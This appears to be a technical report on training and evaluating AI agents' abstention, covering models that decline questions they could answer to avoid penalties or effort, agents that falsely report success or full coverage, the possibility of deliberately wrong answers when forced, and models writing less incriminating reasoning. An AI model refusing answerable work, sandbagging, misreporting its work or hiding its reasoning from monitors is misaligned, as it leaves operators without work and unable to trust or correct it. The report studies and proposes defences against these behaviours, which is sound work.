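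The mix of questions matters because it determines whether answering gains or loses points on average. Che and colleagues suggest that Wei and colleagues avoided collapse because carefully chosen questions and retrieved documents made answering gain points on average. This fits the results with documents, where the untrained Llama model gave more right answers than wrong ones. It fits the tests without documents less well, since Qwen2.5 7B got 30.6% right and 48.1% wrong before training but still answered about a third of the questions afterwards. Losing points on average is therefore not enough to guarantee complete collapse. The model may have distinguished the questions it was likely to get right well enough to keep answering some, or the test questions may have been harder for it than the training questions.

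A higher penalty for wrong answers raises the accuracy an agent needs for answering to score better than abstaining. Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1, for which the intended threshold is already 0.5, so the shift caused by normalization does no harm. Operators who need a threshold of 0.9 can't assume that the same training will work with a penalty of 9.

Larger models usually know more, which helps them stay above the threshold, but size alone is a poor predictor of how often a model abstains. When Gao and colleagues trained two models of similar size with the 1, 0, −1 rule, Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 53.6% of Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and Qwen2.5 7B on 83.0%. Before training, Llama had answered 38.7% correctly and Qwen 23.0%. After training, Qwen's correct answers fell by almost half, to 11.9%, so it was declining many questions it could have answered.

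Results also differ on how well the score for abstaining controls coverage. Jha and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B abstained steadily more as that score rose. When Wei and colleagues raised it from −0.5 to 0.5, abstention rose from 15.4% to 33.7%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* tested scores of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 on three models and three sets of questions, and coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. The studies used different questions and training lengths, and none isolates the reason their results differ.

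Stating different thresholds during training has not solved the problem so far. Terven and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B twelve times, using four recipes with three random seeds each. One recipe varied the threshold in the prompt and used it to calculate the reward. Another showed the same thresholds but always calculated the reward as if the threshold were 0.75. On general-knowledge questions, models trained with the reward that matched the prompt scored 0.036 points per question higher on average, but the 99% interval ran from −0.022 to 0.084, and the fixed reward did better with one of the seeds. The other two planned comparisons, of group size and of how many thresholds the model saw for each question, were also inconclusive.

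The matching reward also didn't make the model more responsive to the threshold than the fixed one did. When the researchers raised the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85, the share of questions the model answered fell by 2.0 points with the matching reward and 2.2 points with the fixed one. Training made the model more cautious overall. The untrained model answered 79.4% of the questions and got 42.9% of those answers wrong. The models trained with the four recipes answered between 27.5% and 46.3%, with error rates between 22.1% and 31.0%.

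### Changing how the model learns to abstain

Gao and colleagues avoid the abstention trap by training in two stages. In both, abstaining scores −1, the same as an error, if any response in the group sampled for a question is right, and 1 if none is. The first stage applies this rule to half the questions and plain accuracy scoring to the rest, so that the model explores what it can answer without ceasing to abstain. The second stage applies the rule to every question. When the first stage used accuracy scoring on all the questions, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, and when it used none, the model was less accurate.

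The table compares the methods on Natural Questions. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions at penalties of 1 and 3.

| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1, 0, −1 | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Two stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |
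| Qwen2.5 7B | Accuracy only | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% | −26.0 | −152.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1, 0, −1 | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 | −3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Two stages | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 | −46.3 |

The two-stage method keeps more right answers, but the simpler rule scores higher in three of the four comparisons. Gao and colleagues rank the two-stage method first for both models because the reliability measure they take from earlier work gives more credit for coverage.

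The method's rule for abstaining also implies a low threshold for answering. Suppose one response in a group of eight is an abstention and the other seven are answers. The abstention earns 1 if all seven answers are wrong and −1 otherwise. If each answer has probability q of being correct, abstaining has the same expected score as answering when q = (1 − q)⁷, or about 0.2. The method therefore encourages many answers that an operator who sets a penalty of 1 or more for wrong answers wouldn't want.

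*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the reward for abstaining to the difficulty of each question. It sets the reward to 1 − 2s, where s is the share of right answers among the attempts in a group. The reward is 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed. In the earlier group with one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, putting this reward directly into the group's scores would give each abstention 0.67 instead of 0. This would raise the group's average and reduce the right answer's advantage from 2.1 to 1.5, in a case where right answers are rare and most useful.

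Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the usual advantages first, then add 1 − 2s to those of the abstentions. The right answer keeps its 2.1, and each abstention rises from 0.7 to 1.4. The gains were modest. The method beat the 1, 0, −1 rule in F1 on 17 of a benchmark's 31 datasets. F1 here combines the share of questions calling for abstention that the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were warranted. Each result comes from a single training run. The adjustment changes sign at s = 0.5, so it doesn't help an operator who needs a different threshold. It also can't get a model that always abstains to start answering again, because s is undefined when a group has no attempts.

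### Keeping the decision out of training

Che and colleagues recommend removing abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the reward combines the Brier score with a bonus for right answers. The operator applies the threshold only when using the model. Since every training response contains an answer and a confidence, the model can't avoid the learning signal by refusing to answer.

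They trained Qwen2.5 1.5B this way on the mixture that had caused the collapse. Coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81, accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the average squared error of the confidence fell from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7B model reached coverage of 0.98 and accuracy of 0.94. The researchers used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so these results don't show that a model trained this way would give reliable probabilities in words.

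*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* trains the model only for accuracy. It handles abstention separately, with a simple classifier fitted afterwards to the model's internal state to predict which answers are right. For a fair comparison with the 1, 0, −1 rule and its variants, the paper set the classifier's cut-off so that both methods answered the same share of questions. The classifier method had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average error rate was 1.5 points lower.

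The same experiment suggests that models trained to abstain do well mainly because they have become better at answering. It compared one such model with the model it was trained from, which was paired with a check that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. When both methods answered the same share of questions, about 84% of the questions each declined were ones the starting model had got wrong. The trained model's remaining advantage came from getting more of its answers right.

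Terven and colleagues also got their clearest gains from a separate selector. They trained an add-on to Qwen3 14B to judge whether a proposed answer was right, and left the model that wrote the answers unchanged. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own judgement, the selector raised the share of general-knowledge questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the three selectors took 1.9 hours in total, compared with 23.7 hours for the twelve reinforcement-learning runs.

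The selector was less successful on Natural Questions, where it scored an average of −0.012 per question, slightly worse than never answering. Terven and colleagues, like Moon, had fitted the conversion from scores to probabilities only on general-knowledge questions. An operator could refit this conversion without retraining the agent. That is a strong reason to keep the decision whether to answer outside the model if the operator needs to change the threshold.

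### What to log during training

Developers who still want the model itself to decide when to answer can check for the first condition of collapse before training by making it answer every training question and comparing its accuracy with the intended threshold. If accuracy is lower, answering everything loses points, and they can add easier questions or start with a smaller penalty. Neither change guarantees success, but both weaken the initial incentive to stop answering.

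The average reward is a misleading sign of progress. At L = 3, a model that answers a random 88% of the invented tasks averages −0.053 points per task. If it answers only 10%, still at random, the average rises to −0.006, and at 0.1% it is −0.00006. On a chart, the reward rises quickly and then levels off near zero, much like a successful run. A model that had learned to answer only the easy tasks would average 0.48. So a reward that rises toward zero and stays there is a warning sign whenever the model could earn a positive score by answering selectively.

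Coverage helps tell these cases apart, particularly if the developer logs it separately for easy and hard tasks. On the invented tasks, coverage should fall from 100% to 60% at L = 3, with none of the fall coming from the easy tasks. The developer can also log the share of groups that contain only abstentions, since the model no longer learns anything from those groups about when to answer.

If coverage of easy questions falls, the next check is forced-answer accuracy, or how often the model is right when it isn't allowed to abstain. If this also falls, the model is losing the ability to answer. If it stays high, as it did at 94% to 97% in the collapsed runs, the model is refusing questions it can answer. These checks have to start early because Che and colleagues saw the collapse within ten steps. A developer who tests the model every 50 or 100 steps might see it only after it has stopped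 answering.

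## Checking whether "I don't know" is true

A rating that puts abstentions above errors also gives agents a reason to abstain when they know the answer or could find it. Abstaining saves work and avoids the risk of a penalty. A false "I don't know" is also hard to disprove, because it is a claim about what the agent knows and an operator can't check it against the right answer. Models that training has made too cautious also decline questions they can answer. The checks below catch both kinds of false abstention.

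### Abstaining to save work

Suppose the error penalty L is 3 and an agent would have a 0.85 chance of being right after working on a task. Its expected score is 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.40 points. If the agent counts the work as a loss of 0.5 points, answering leaves it with −0.10 and abstaining with 0, so it abstains. In general, counting the work as a loss of k points raises the answering threshold from L/(1 + L) to (L + k)/(1 + L), here from 0.75 to 0.875.

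An agent can have a similar reason to avoid extra work, even though software doesn't get tired. A developer may penalize long responses in training, or an operator may deduct points for computing time. If the extra work is also a burden on the operator, and 0.5 points fairly reflects that burden, declining is the right decision. "I don't know" is still misleading, because the agent could have found a fairly reliable answer but judged that it wasn't worth the work, and an operator who knew that might raise the budget.

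Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained small models on logic puzzles with different error penalties and read 44 of the resulting abstentions. In 59% of them the model cited time or effort, with phrases like "This is taking too long", and in only 23% did it say the puzzle was too hard. A model trained without a penalty solved one of the puzzles on every attempt, while the model trained with a penalty of 10 declined it 72% of the time, in one case after following the first model's reasoning almost to the solution. This shows models giving up on puzzles that were within reach, but it isn't clear evidence of laziness. Responses that ran past 4,096 tokens lost points, so the models had a reason to stop before the limit, and with a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident.

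### Collecting credit for declined tasks

A credit rule that gives t points for each abstention ranks agents the same way as a penalty rule that subtracts points for errors only when all the agents face the same tasks. If an agent accepts n tasks, its total under the credit rule is (1 − t) times its total under the penalty rule, plus t × n. An agent that chooses its own tasks can increase t × n by accepting more of them.

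With t = 0.75, an agent that answers the 600 easy tasks from the invented example earns 570 points. If it then accepts another 1,000 tasks and declines to answer any of them, it earns 750 more for almost no work.

Deducting t points for each accepted task removes the incentive. With t = 0.75, a right answer earns 0.25 points, an abstention 0 and an error −0.75, which is the penalty rule divided by 4. Ranking agents by their average score per accepted task also makes the two rules equivalent again, although agents can still raise their average by accepting only easy tasks. Neither change affects the agent that abstains to save effort, because it would abstain even for zero points.

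### Why checking the answer may not be enough

*I Don't Know* (Backus and Little, 2020) models a similar problem with human advisers. An expert cares almost entirely about appearing competent. The expert is competent with probability p_g, and the question is answerable with probability p_e. A competent expert learns the answer if the question is answerable, and otherwise learns that it is unanswerable. An incompetent expert learns nothing, including whether the question is answerable. The expert then gives one of two possible answers or admits ignorance. The audience may check something afterwards, and then estimates how likely the expert is to be competent.

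Suppose p_g = 0.6, p_e = 0.3 and each answer is equally likely to be right. The table shows the estimate an expert without an answer can expect from an audience that starts out believing experts are honest.

| What the audience checks | Competent, admits ignorance | Competent, guesses | Incompetent, admits ignorance | Incompetent, guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.51 | 1 | 0.51 | 1 |
| The answer | 0.51 | at least 0.76 | 0.51 | at least 0.76 |
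| Whether the question was answerable | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.60 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

Admitting ignorance lowers the audience's estimate that the expert is competent from 0.6 to 0.51, because incompetent experts are ignorant more often. When the audience checks only the answer, a lucky guess raises the estimate to 1. A wrong guess shows that the expert didn't know, but so would saying "I don't know". Competent experts facing an impossible question have the same odds of guessing right and the same incentives as incompetent ones, so Backus and Little assume that both behave alike. Under that assumption, a wrong guess can't lower the estimate below 0.51, so guessing is always the better choice for an expert who doesn't know.

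Checking whether the question was answerable, called difficulty validation, separates the two. A competent expert without an answer knows the check will show that the question was impossible, so admitting ignorance is safe and a guess would be exposed. An incompetent expert takes a risk either way, because admitting ignorance looks bad if the question was answerable, which happens 30% of the time, and guessing looks bad if it wasn't. The incompetent expert also prefers honesty as long as p_e is at most p_g/(1 + p_g), which is 0.375 here. For this check to work on its own, experts must also care at least slightly about the decision that follows. Otherwise those who know the answer have no reason to report it correctly.

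Most work that operators give to agents is answerable. With p_e = 0.8, an incompetent expert expects 0.12 from admitting ignorance and 0.8 from guessing, so only competent experts ever say "I don't know". Backus and Little's *Supplemental Information for "I Don't Know"* (2020) shows that checking the answer as well relaxes the condition for honesty to p_e ≤ p_g/(p_g + p_1), where p_1 is the chance that the best guess is right. With two possible answers, the limit is only 0.55, still below 0.8. On an open-ended question where a blind guess is right 5% of the time, the limit rises to 0.92, so the two checks together could keep even incompetent agents honest.

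The difficulty check also works only if some questions are impossible for every expert. If a few experts can solve the hard questions, answering one no longer proves that the expert was guessing. Backus and Little find that when competence and difficulty vary continuously and the audience checks both, full honesty requires between a fifth and a half of all questions to be impossible for every expert.

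In earlier work, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen found that experts who care about their reputation generally don't report everything they know, even when the audience later sees the outcome. In their models, experts differ in how precise their information is. Backus and Little also vary the difficulty of the question, which competent experts can recognise and incompetent ones can't. The audience can then check the difficulty as well as the outcome.

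### Where AI agents fit the theory badly

Unlike Backus and Little's audience, an operator can fix the points in advance. If wrong answers always lose 3 points and abstentions lose none, checking answers is enough to discourage guessing, whatever an error implies about competence. The theory matters again when customers ignore the score and choose whichever agent seems to know most. It also helps operators who want to know whether an abstention was honest, which they can't learn from penalizing errors.

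The theory assumes that competent experts recognise impossible questions, which is doubtful for language models. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. Some unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, are unclear about what the user wants, or leave out a necessary fact, such as the weight of a dog whose owner asks for a dose in milligrams. Models abstained on anywhere from nearly all the unanswerable questions, in one set of famous unknowns, to almost none, in a set of medical cases.

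Larger models did little better than smaller ones at abstaining. In two direct comparisons, models fine-tuned for step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, although they solved more of the answerable problems. A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model.

These models are now old, but newer results are similar. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found abstention rates between 18.6% and 41.4% on questions with missing information. Often the models had noticed the problem. After ordinary reinforcement learning, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model recognised in its reasoning that information was missing on 77.8% of such questions but abstained on only 63.6%. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning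 models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to act on it. So agents have some of the knowledge that difficulty validation relies on, but they don't always use it when deciding what to report.

Gu and colleagues nearly closed this gap by training models to judge whether a question is answerable before trying to solve it. But their reward is flawed because it treats questions as either answerable or not. Abstaining earns 1 point on an incomplete question but loses 1 on a complete one, where a wrong answer earns 0. A model that recognises a complete question but doesn't know the answer therefore scores better by making something up.

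Backus and Little's competent expert can solve every answerable question, but real agents can solve only some. "I don't know" is therefore often an honest reply to a question that another agent could answer. If an operator treats every such reply as a failure, agents will go back to guessing.

### Planting questions with known status

The simplest way to check whether "I don't know" is true is to mix in questions that the operator already knows can or can't be answered. Removing one necessary fact from a solvable problem makes it unanswerable without changing its style. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) builds its impossible puzzles this way, which lets it compare each one with a solvable twin. For example, an operator could ask for the total of an invoice twice, once with every price listed and once with a price missing.

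Each incomplete question needs a complete version because an agent that declines everything would handle every impossible question correctly. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses 8,220 prompts from AbstentionBench, of which 44.7% are unanswerable, so declining them all would be right less than half the time. With 100 pairs, an agent that declines 80 of the incomplete versions and 5 of the complete ones is telling them apart. An agent that declines 80 of the incomplete versions and 60 of the complete ones is probably avoiding work or is far too cautious.

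The operator should fill the solvable half with questions that the agent has answered reliably when it had to answer, because otherwise an abstention might be honest. Questions in the impossible half have to be impossible even with the agent's tools, since a web search can settle a question about recent events that a model couldn't answer from memory. Both halves also need to look like ordinary work and change often, or an agent could learn to recognise the test questions and be honest only on them.

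Operators can also base pay on planted questions. *Double or Nothing* (2014) studies crowd workers who can choose "I'm not sure", where the employer already knows the answers to a few of the questions. A worker's bonus doubles for each of these answered correctly, stays the same for each one skipped, and disappears if any is answered wrong. Doubling makes answering worthwhile when a worker is more than 50% confident, and multiplying by 4/3 instead would raise that threshold to 75%. The paper proves that only this kind of rule both rewards honest skipping and pays the minimum to workers who get every check question they attempt wrong. A worker can still skip everything and keep the starting bonus, so an operator who uses the rule for agents should keep that bonus small.

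### Forcing an answer and asking another agent

For real tasks, the operator can rerun a sample of abstentions without the option to abstain. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, did this with three commercial models on true-or-false logic questions. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the questions, although every question had an answer. When asked those questions again without "Unknown", they got about 66% right, where guessing would give 50%. They also chose the third option about as often when it was an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean". In another family of models, the larger versions mostly avoided the problem.

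Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could answer but chose not to. Whether they should have answered depends on the penalty, L. At 66% accuracy, answering gains an average of 0.32 points per question when L = 1 and loses 0.36 when L = 3. An operator should therefore compare forced-answer accuracy with the answering threshold, not chance. A sample of 100 gives a margin of error of about 9 percentage points.

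An overall average can hide false abstentions among honest ones. Suppose that at L = 3 the invented agent declines all 150 hard tasks and all 250 medium ones, as it should, but also declines 100 easy ones to save work. If the operator forces answers to all 500, the agent gets 260 right, or 52%, which is well below the 75% threshold, so the abstentions look justified. The operator sees the agent's 95% accuracy on the easy tasks only after separating the results by difficulty.

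The operator can also deduct points for false abstentions. In the effort example, working leaves the agent 0.10 points worse off than abstaining. Suppose the operator forces an answer on one abstention in ten and deducts 1.5 points when that answer is right. Abstaining then loses the agent 0.1 × 1.5 × 0.85 = 0.13 points on average, so working is the better choice. Honest agents will also lose points when their forced guesses happen to be right, but the effect is small. For tasks that take no effort, the confidence above which answering is better than abstaining falls only from 0.75 to 0.72.

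An agent that knows it will be penalized for saying "I don't know" when it could have answered correctly can avoid the penalty by deliberately giving a wrong answer when forced to try. The operator should therefore run the forced attempt in a fresh conversation that doesn't mention the earlier abstention, and reward only accuracy there. This is easier with software than with human experts, because a second copy of the agent doesn't remember what the first one said.

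Giving a declined task to another agent is often an easier check, because the operator may have to reassign the task anyway. Mohamadi and colleagues compared models trained with and without error penalties on competition mathematics. On 154 of the 2,538 problems, the model trained with a penalty of 1 usually declined to answer. The model trained without a penalty got 33.6% of those right, compared with 88.5% of all the problems, so the first model was mostly right to decline. The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined 878 problems, and the model trained without a penalty got 75.2% of them right, which is still below the 91% accuracy needed to justify answering under that penalty.

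They also passed each declined problem to a model trained with a penalty of 5. It answered about two thirds of them and was right on 88% of its answers, just short of what a penalty of 10 requires. All these models came from the same starting model, so the comparison is fairly informative. If an unrelated agent succeeds, the task was answerable, but the first agent may still have been unable to do it. If every agent fails, the task may be impossible, or they may all lack the same knowledge.

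Backus and Little suggest paying some experts a flat fee and asking them only whether the evidence on a question is solid. In an earlier version of their paper, *I Don't Know* (2018), they also argue that experts should be managed by other experts, who can recognise an unanswerable question. An operator could similarly have a separate agent judge whether declined tasks were answerable, and score that agent only on planted questions.

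### Asking agents for their reasons

An operator who requires a reason for each abstention can respond more usefully. If the task lacks information, the operator can supply it. If the task is beyond the agent, a stronger agent or a better tool may help. If it would cost too much, the operator can extend the budget. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 18 models could tell the first two cases apart. The models had to answer, declare the question uncertain or say they couldn't solve it. Asking for the reason didn't lower accuracy compared with allowing a plain "I don't know".

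Most models were much better at spotting flawed questions than at recognising their own failures. On questions that required knowledge, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0% for spotting flawed questions and 29.0% for recognising its own failures, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Reasoning often made models worse at recognising their own failures. On mathematics, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8% for this and the reasoning version scored zero, though the two were about equally accurate.

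A model's stated reason for abstaining is weak evidence by itself. When Ling and colleagues asked models why they had chosen "Unknown", the models called the question unanswerable in at least 94.6% of cases, although all the questions had answers. Mohamadi and colleagues found that their models gave similar reasons whether an abstention had avoided an error or passed up a puzzle that a less cautious model usually solved.

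"I don't know" is more useful when it is specific enough to test. An agent that says an invoice can't be totalled should have to name the missing price. The operator can then check whether the price is missing, supply it and run the task again. If the agent still declines, the missing price wasn't the whole reason. "This is beyond me" can't be tested that way, so an agent that is penalized for false claims about the question will tend to say that instead. The operator should therefore require an answer more often when the agent abstains for that kind of reason.

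### When stopping early is efficient

An agent that stops partway through a task may be avoiding work, or it may have learned that the task isn't worth finishing. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L = 3, and a quick look at the task deducts 0.1. After looking, the agent learns that its chance of being right if it finishes is either 0.95 or 0.1, each equally likely. Finishing deducts another 0.4. An agent that commits to answering before it looks loses 1.4 points on average. If it looks first and finishes only the promising tasks, it earns 0.4 on each of those after the deduction for finishing, so it averages 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.1 points. The agent should ignore points already deducted and continue whenever the score it expects from answering is higher than the remaining deduction.

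In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) formalise a similar rule for language models. The model should stop reasoning and abstain once its probability of reaching the right answer falls below the reward for abstaining. They prove that, with perfect estimates of this probability, the rule is never worse than always finishing or deciding only at the start whether to abstain. To estimate the probability, they trained a small network on the model's internal state.

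Phi-3, a small model, solved 16% of the olympiad mathematics problems used to test the rule. When it used the rule to abstain on 90% of them, 64% of its remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the other methods. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91% at the same abstention rate, while the best alternative reached 75%. Deciding from the question alone saved somewhat more computation, because the model never started on the problems it declined.

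More effort can also make abstention less reliable. Kirichenko and colleagues found that letting a model reason longer raised its accuracy but generally didn't help it abstain, and sometimes made it worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports its result in its title. An operator who demands a minimum amount of work before every abstention could therefore get more invented answers to impossible questions. A better test is to let a random sample of the stopped attempts run to the end and see whether they succeed often enough to be worth finishing.

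## Finding wrong answers and failures that nobody reported

An error penalty only discourages errors that the operator finds. When the operator marks a wrong answer as right, the agent earns a point and has less reason to say "I don't know". The same happens when an agent fails at a task and submits a confident report.

### How missed errors lower the answering threshold

The detection rate d is the probability that the operator discovers a wrong answer and counts it. Suppose the operator logs all other wrong answers as right. A wrong answer then loses L points with probability d and earns 1 point with probability 1 − d, which averages 1 − d(1 + L). An answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of

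q + (1 − q)[1 − d(1 + L)] = 1 − d(1 − q)(1 + L).

Abstaining still scores 0, so answering is better when q is above 1 − 1/(d(1 + L)). If the operator catches every error, d is 1 and the threshold is the familiar L/(1 + L). If d(1 + L) is 1 or less, the threshold is zero, and any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. The table applies the formula to the invented 1,000 tasks at L = 3.

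| Detection rate d | Threshold | Answer all | Answer easy and medium | Answer easy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.75 | −60 | 330 | 480 |
| 60% | 0.58 | 364 | 538 | 528 |
| 25% | 0 | 735 | 720 | 570 |
| 10% | 0 | 894 | 798 | 588 |

If only 25% of wrong answers are detected, an agent that answers every question scores 735 points, while one that abstains when its confidence is below 0.75, as the operator intended, scores 570. The first agent's log shows about 934 right answers and 66 wrong ones, although 265 were wrong. If only 10% of wrong answers are detected, each one earns 0.6 points on average, so the agent gains even from answers it knows are wrong.

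The operator can restore the intended threshold by raising the penalty to (1 + L)/d − 1, which is 15 for L = 3 and d = 25%. The expected scores then return to those in the first row. But the larger penalty also quadruples the agent's reward for making errors harder to find, because an error that escapes notice now saves it 16 points instead of 4. If the agent can word its errors so that the operator finds 20% of them instead of 25%, it gains 0.8 points per error, compared with 0.2 under the original penalty.

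A larger penalty also makes the score depend more on luck. If a careful agent gets 30 easy tasks wrong, chance variation in which errors the operator catches gives its score a standard deviation of about 38 points at L = 15, compared with 9 at L = 3. Better detection avoids both problems because it allows a smaller penalty. At d = 50%, L = 7 is enough.

If an agent knows it has failed, admitting the failure scores 0, like an abstention, while claiming success has an expected score of 1 − d(1 + L). Admitting the failure is better only if d is above 1/(1 + L), which is 50% at L = 1, 25% at L = 3 and 10% at L = 9. An operator can lower this threshold by awarding points for the admission. These conditions are derived from the scoring rule, not from experiments, and they assume that the agent maximises its score and knows how likely the operator is to catch it.

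*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies the same trade-off for people who apply for benefits or loans they don't qualify for. An applicant who lies can expect to gain the payment minus the penalty times the probability of an audit. In this model, a bigger penalty never leaves the auditor worse off, but only because an audit always exposes the lie. That assumption fails for an AI agent that can disguise its errors.

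### How often agents claim success after failing

In the simulated customer-service conversations that Advani studied, agents falsely claimed success in just under half of their failures with airline and retail customers, but in only 3% of their failures with telecom customers. The difference may be because the simulated telecom customers could check the result themselves, but telecom was the only setting where customers could do this, and it had only 15 false claims. The share also varied between models, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which tended to reason that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

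*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on long reviews that the agents could finish. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as a code repository or a collection of mathematical proofs, and report how it had scoped the review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent or one of its helper agents had seen at least one line unique to that file.

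Even by that lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Claude Opus 5 misled the reader least often, in 59.0% of its incomplete runs, and GPT-5.6 Luna most often, in 96.2%. The choice of tasks probably raised these rates, because Smyth and colleagues made the file collections large after finding that simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour.

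False claims are also common in ordinary work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found that 37% contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, often alongside real edits and passing tests. One agent pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy", but it had relied on a health check of an older version. After a challenge, resolving the problem typically took three more messages from the user and about six minutes of agent time.

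User complaints give a lower figure, partly because users can only complain about what they notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies failures that users described, and 10.3% of them involved an agent misreporting what it had done.

The newest models seem to report their work more honestly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty. When the search tool was broken, Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 likewise describes it as less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. Neither comparison shows how often an operator should expect false reports in ordinary work.

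OpenAI also found that Astra has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. False claims may therefore be getting rarer but harder to find, at least for an operator who looks for them in the model's reasoning.

### Checking the report against the record

Having another language model read the conversation and judge whether the task succeeded is inexpensive, but it worked poorly when Advani tried it with five models and several prompts. None separated false successes from real ones with an AUROC above 0.65, where 0.5 is chance, even with the full task specification. The judges tended to rate a conversation as successful if the agent used confident language, whatever the outcome.

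A simple classifier based on word frequencies did much better. An operator who reviewed the 10% of conversations it ranked most suspicious would see 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% using the best judge. About half of the conversations flagged by the classifier would be false alarms. If the operator recognized every false success among them, the detection rate would be 0.72, well above the 0.25 needed to make admitting failure worthwhile at L = 3. With the judge, claiming success would remain the better choice unless L was above 6.7.

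Those figures come from agents that weren't trying to avoid the classifier. When Advani rewrote admissions of failure in a confident style, 20% to 25% of the verdicts changed, and training an agent against the classifier would reward that style. The classifier also depends on the vocabulary of the work. Its AUROC was about 0.83 on new tasks of the kind it was trained on, but below 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and applied it to retail ones, or the reverse.

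A language model is a much more useful checker if it compares each claim with the agent's record of commands and results. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* describes such a checker, built with GPT-6 Astra and guided by a list of common discrepancies. It flagged 87% of the false or unsupported claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. When the same model had the same records but only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, it flagged 60%, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The comparison left out claims that the records couldn't settle.

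Sometimes the transcript contains false information. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success message and finished without checking the order's status. A checker reading the transcript would see the same message. Across the experiment's altered tasks, four of the six text-based agents declared nearly every run complete, and 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. To catch such failures, the operator has to check the order itself.

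### Auditing a sample of the work

An audit is a thorough check of this kind, in which someone inspects the final result or repeats the work. Operators can rarely audit everything. If audits find 80% of errors and the operator audits 30% of tasks, auditing detects 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of errors, just below the rate needed to make admitting failure worthwhile at L = 3.

A random sample also lets the operator estimate how many errors the routine checks miss. In the earlier example of an operator who finds 60% of the wrong answers, the log has 841 answers marked right and 159 marked wrong. If the operator audits 100 of the 841 and finds that 13 are wrong, the 841 probably include about 109 errors, for a detection rate of 159/268, or 59%. With only 100 audits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 76%, so the penalty needed for a threshold of 0.75 is between about 4 and 7.

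If an audit of 300 randomly chosen tasks marked as successes finds no failures, the upper limit on the share that actually failed is about 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true share were 1%, a sample of 300 would contain no failures only about 5% of the time. If audits catch only 70% of failures, the limit rises to about 1.4%.

Common failures take far fewer random checks to find than rare ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes testing whether researchers still understand work that AI has done for them. It calculates that if a quarter of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if 5% of the work would fail, and about 460 if 1% would.

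Operators can also plant errors and check whether agents report them. Smyth and colleagues hid one to four defects in each set of files. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for runs that covered every file. Agents reported 83% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 2% when they hadn't. A miss is therefore good but imperfect evidence of skipped reading. At these rates, if an agent reads all the relevant lines for 80% of defects, about 59% of its misses will be defects whose lines it didn't fully read.

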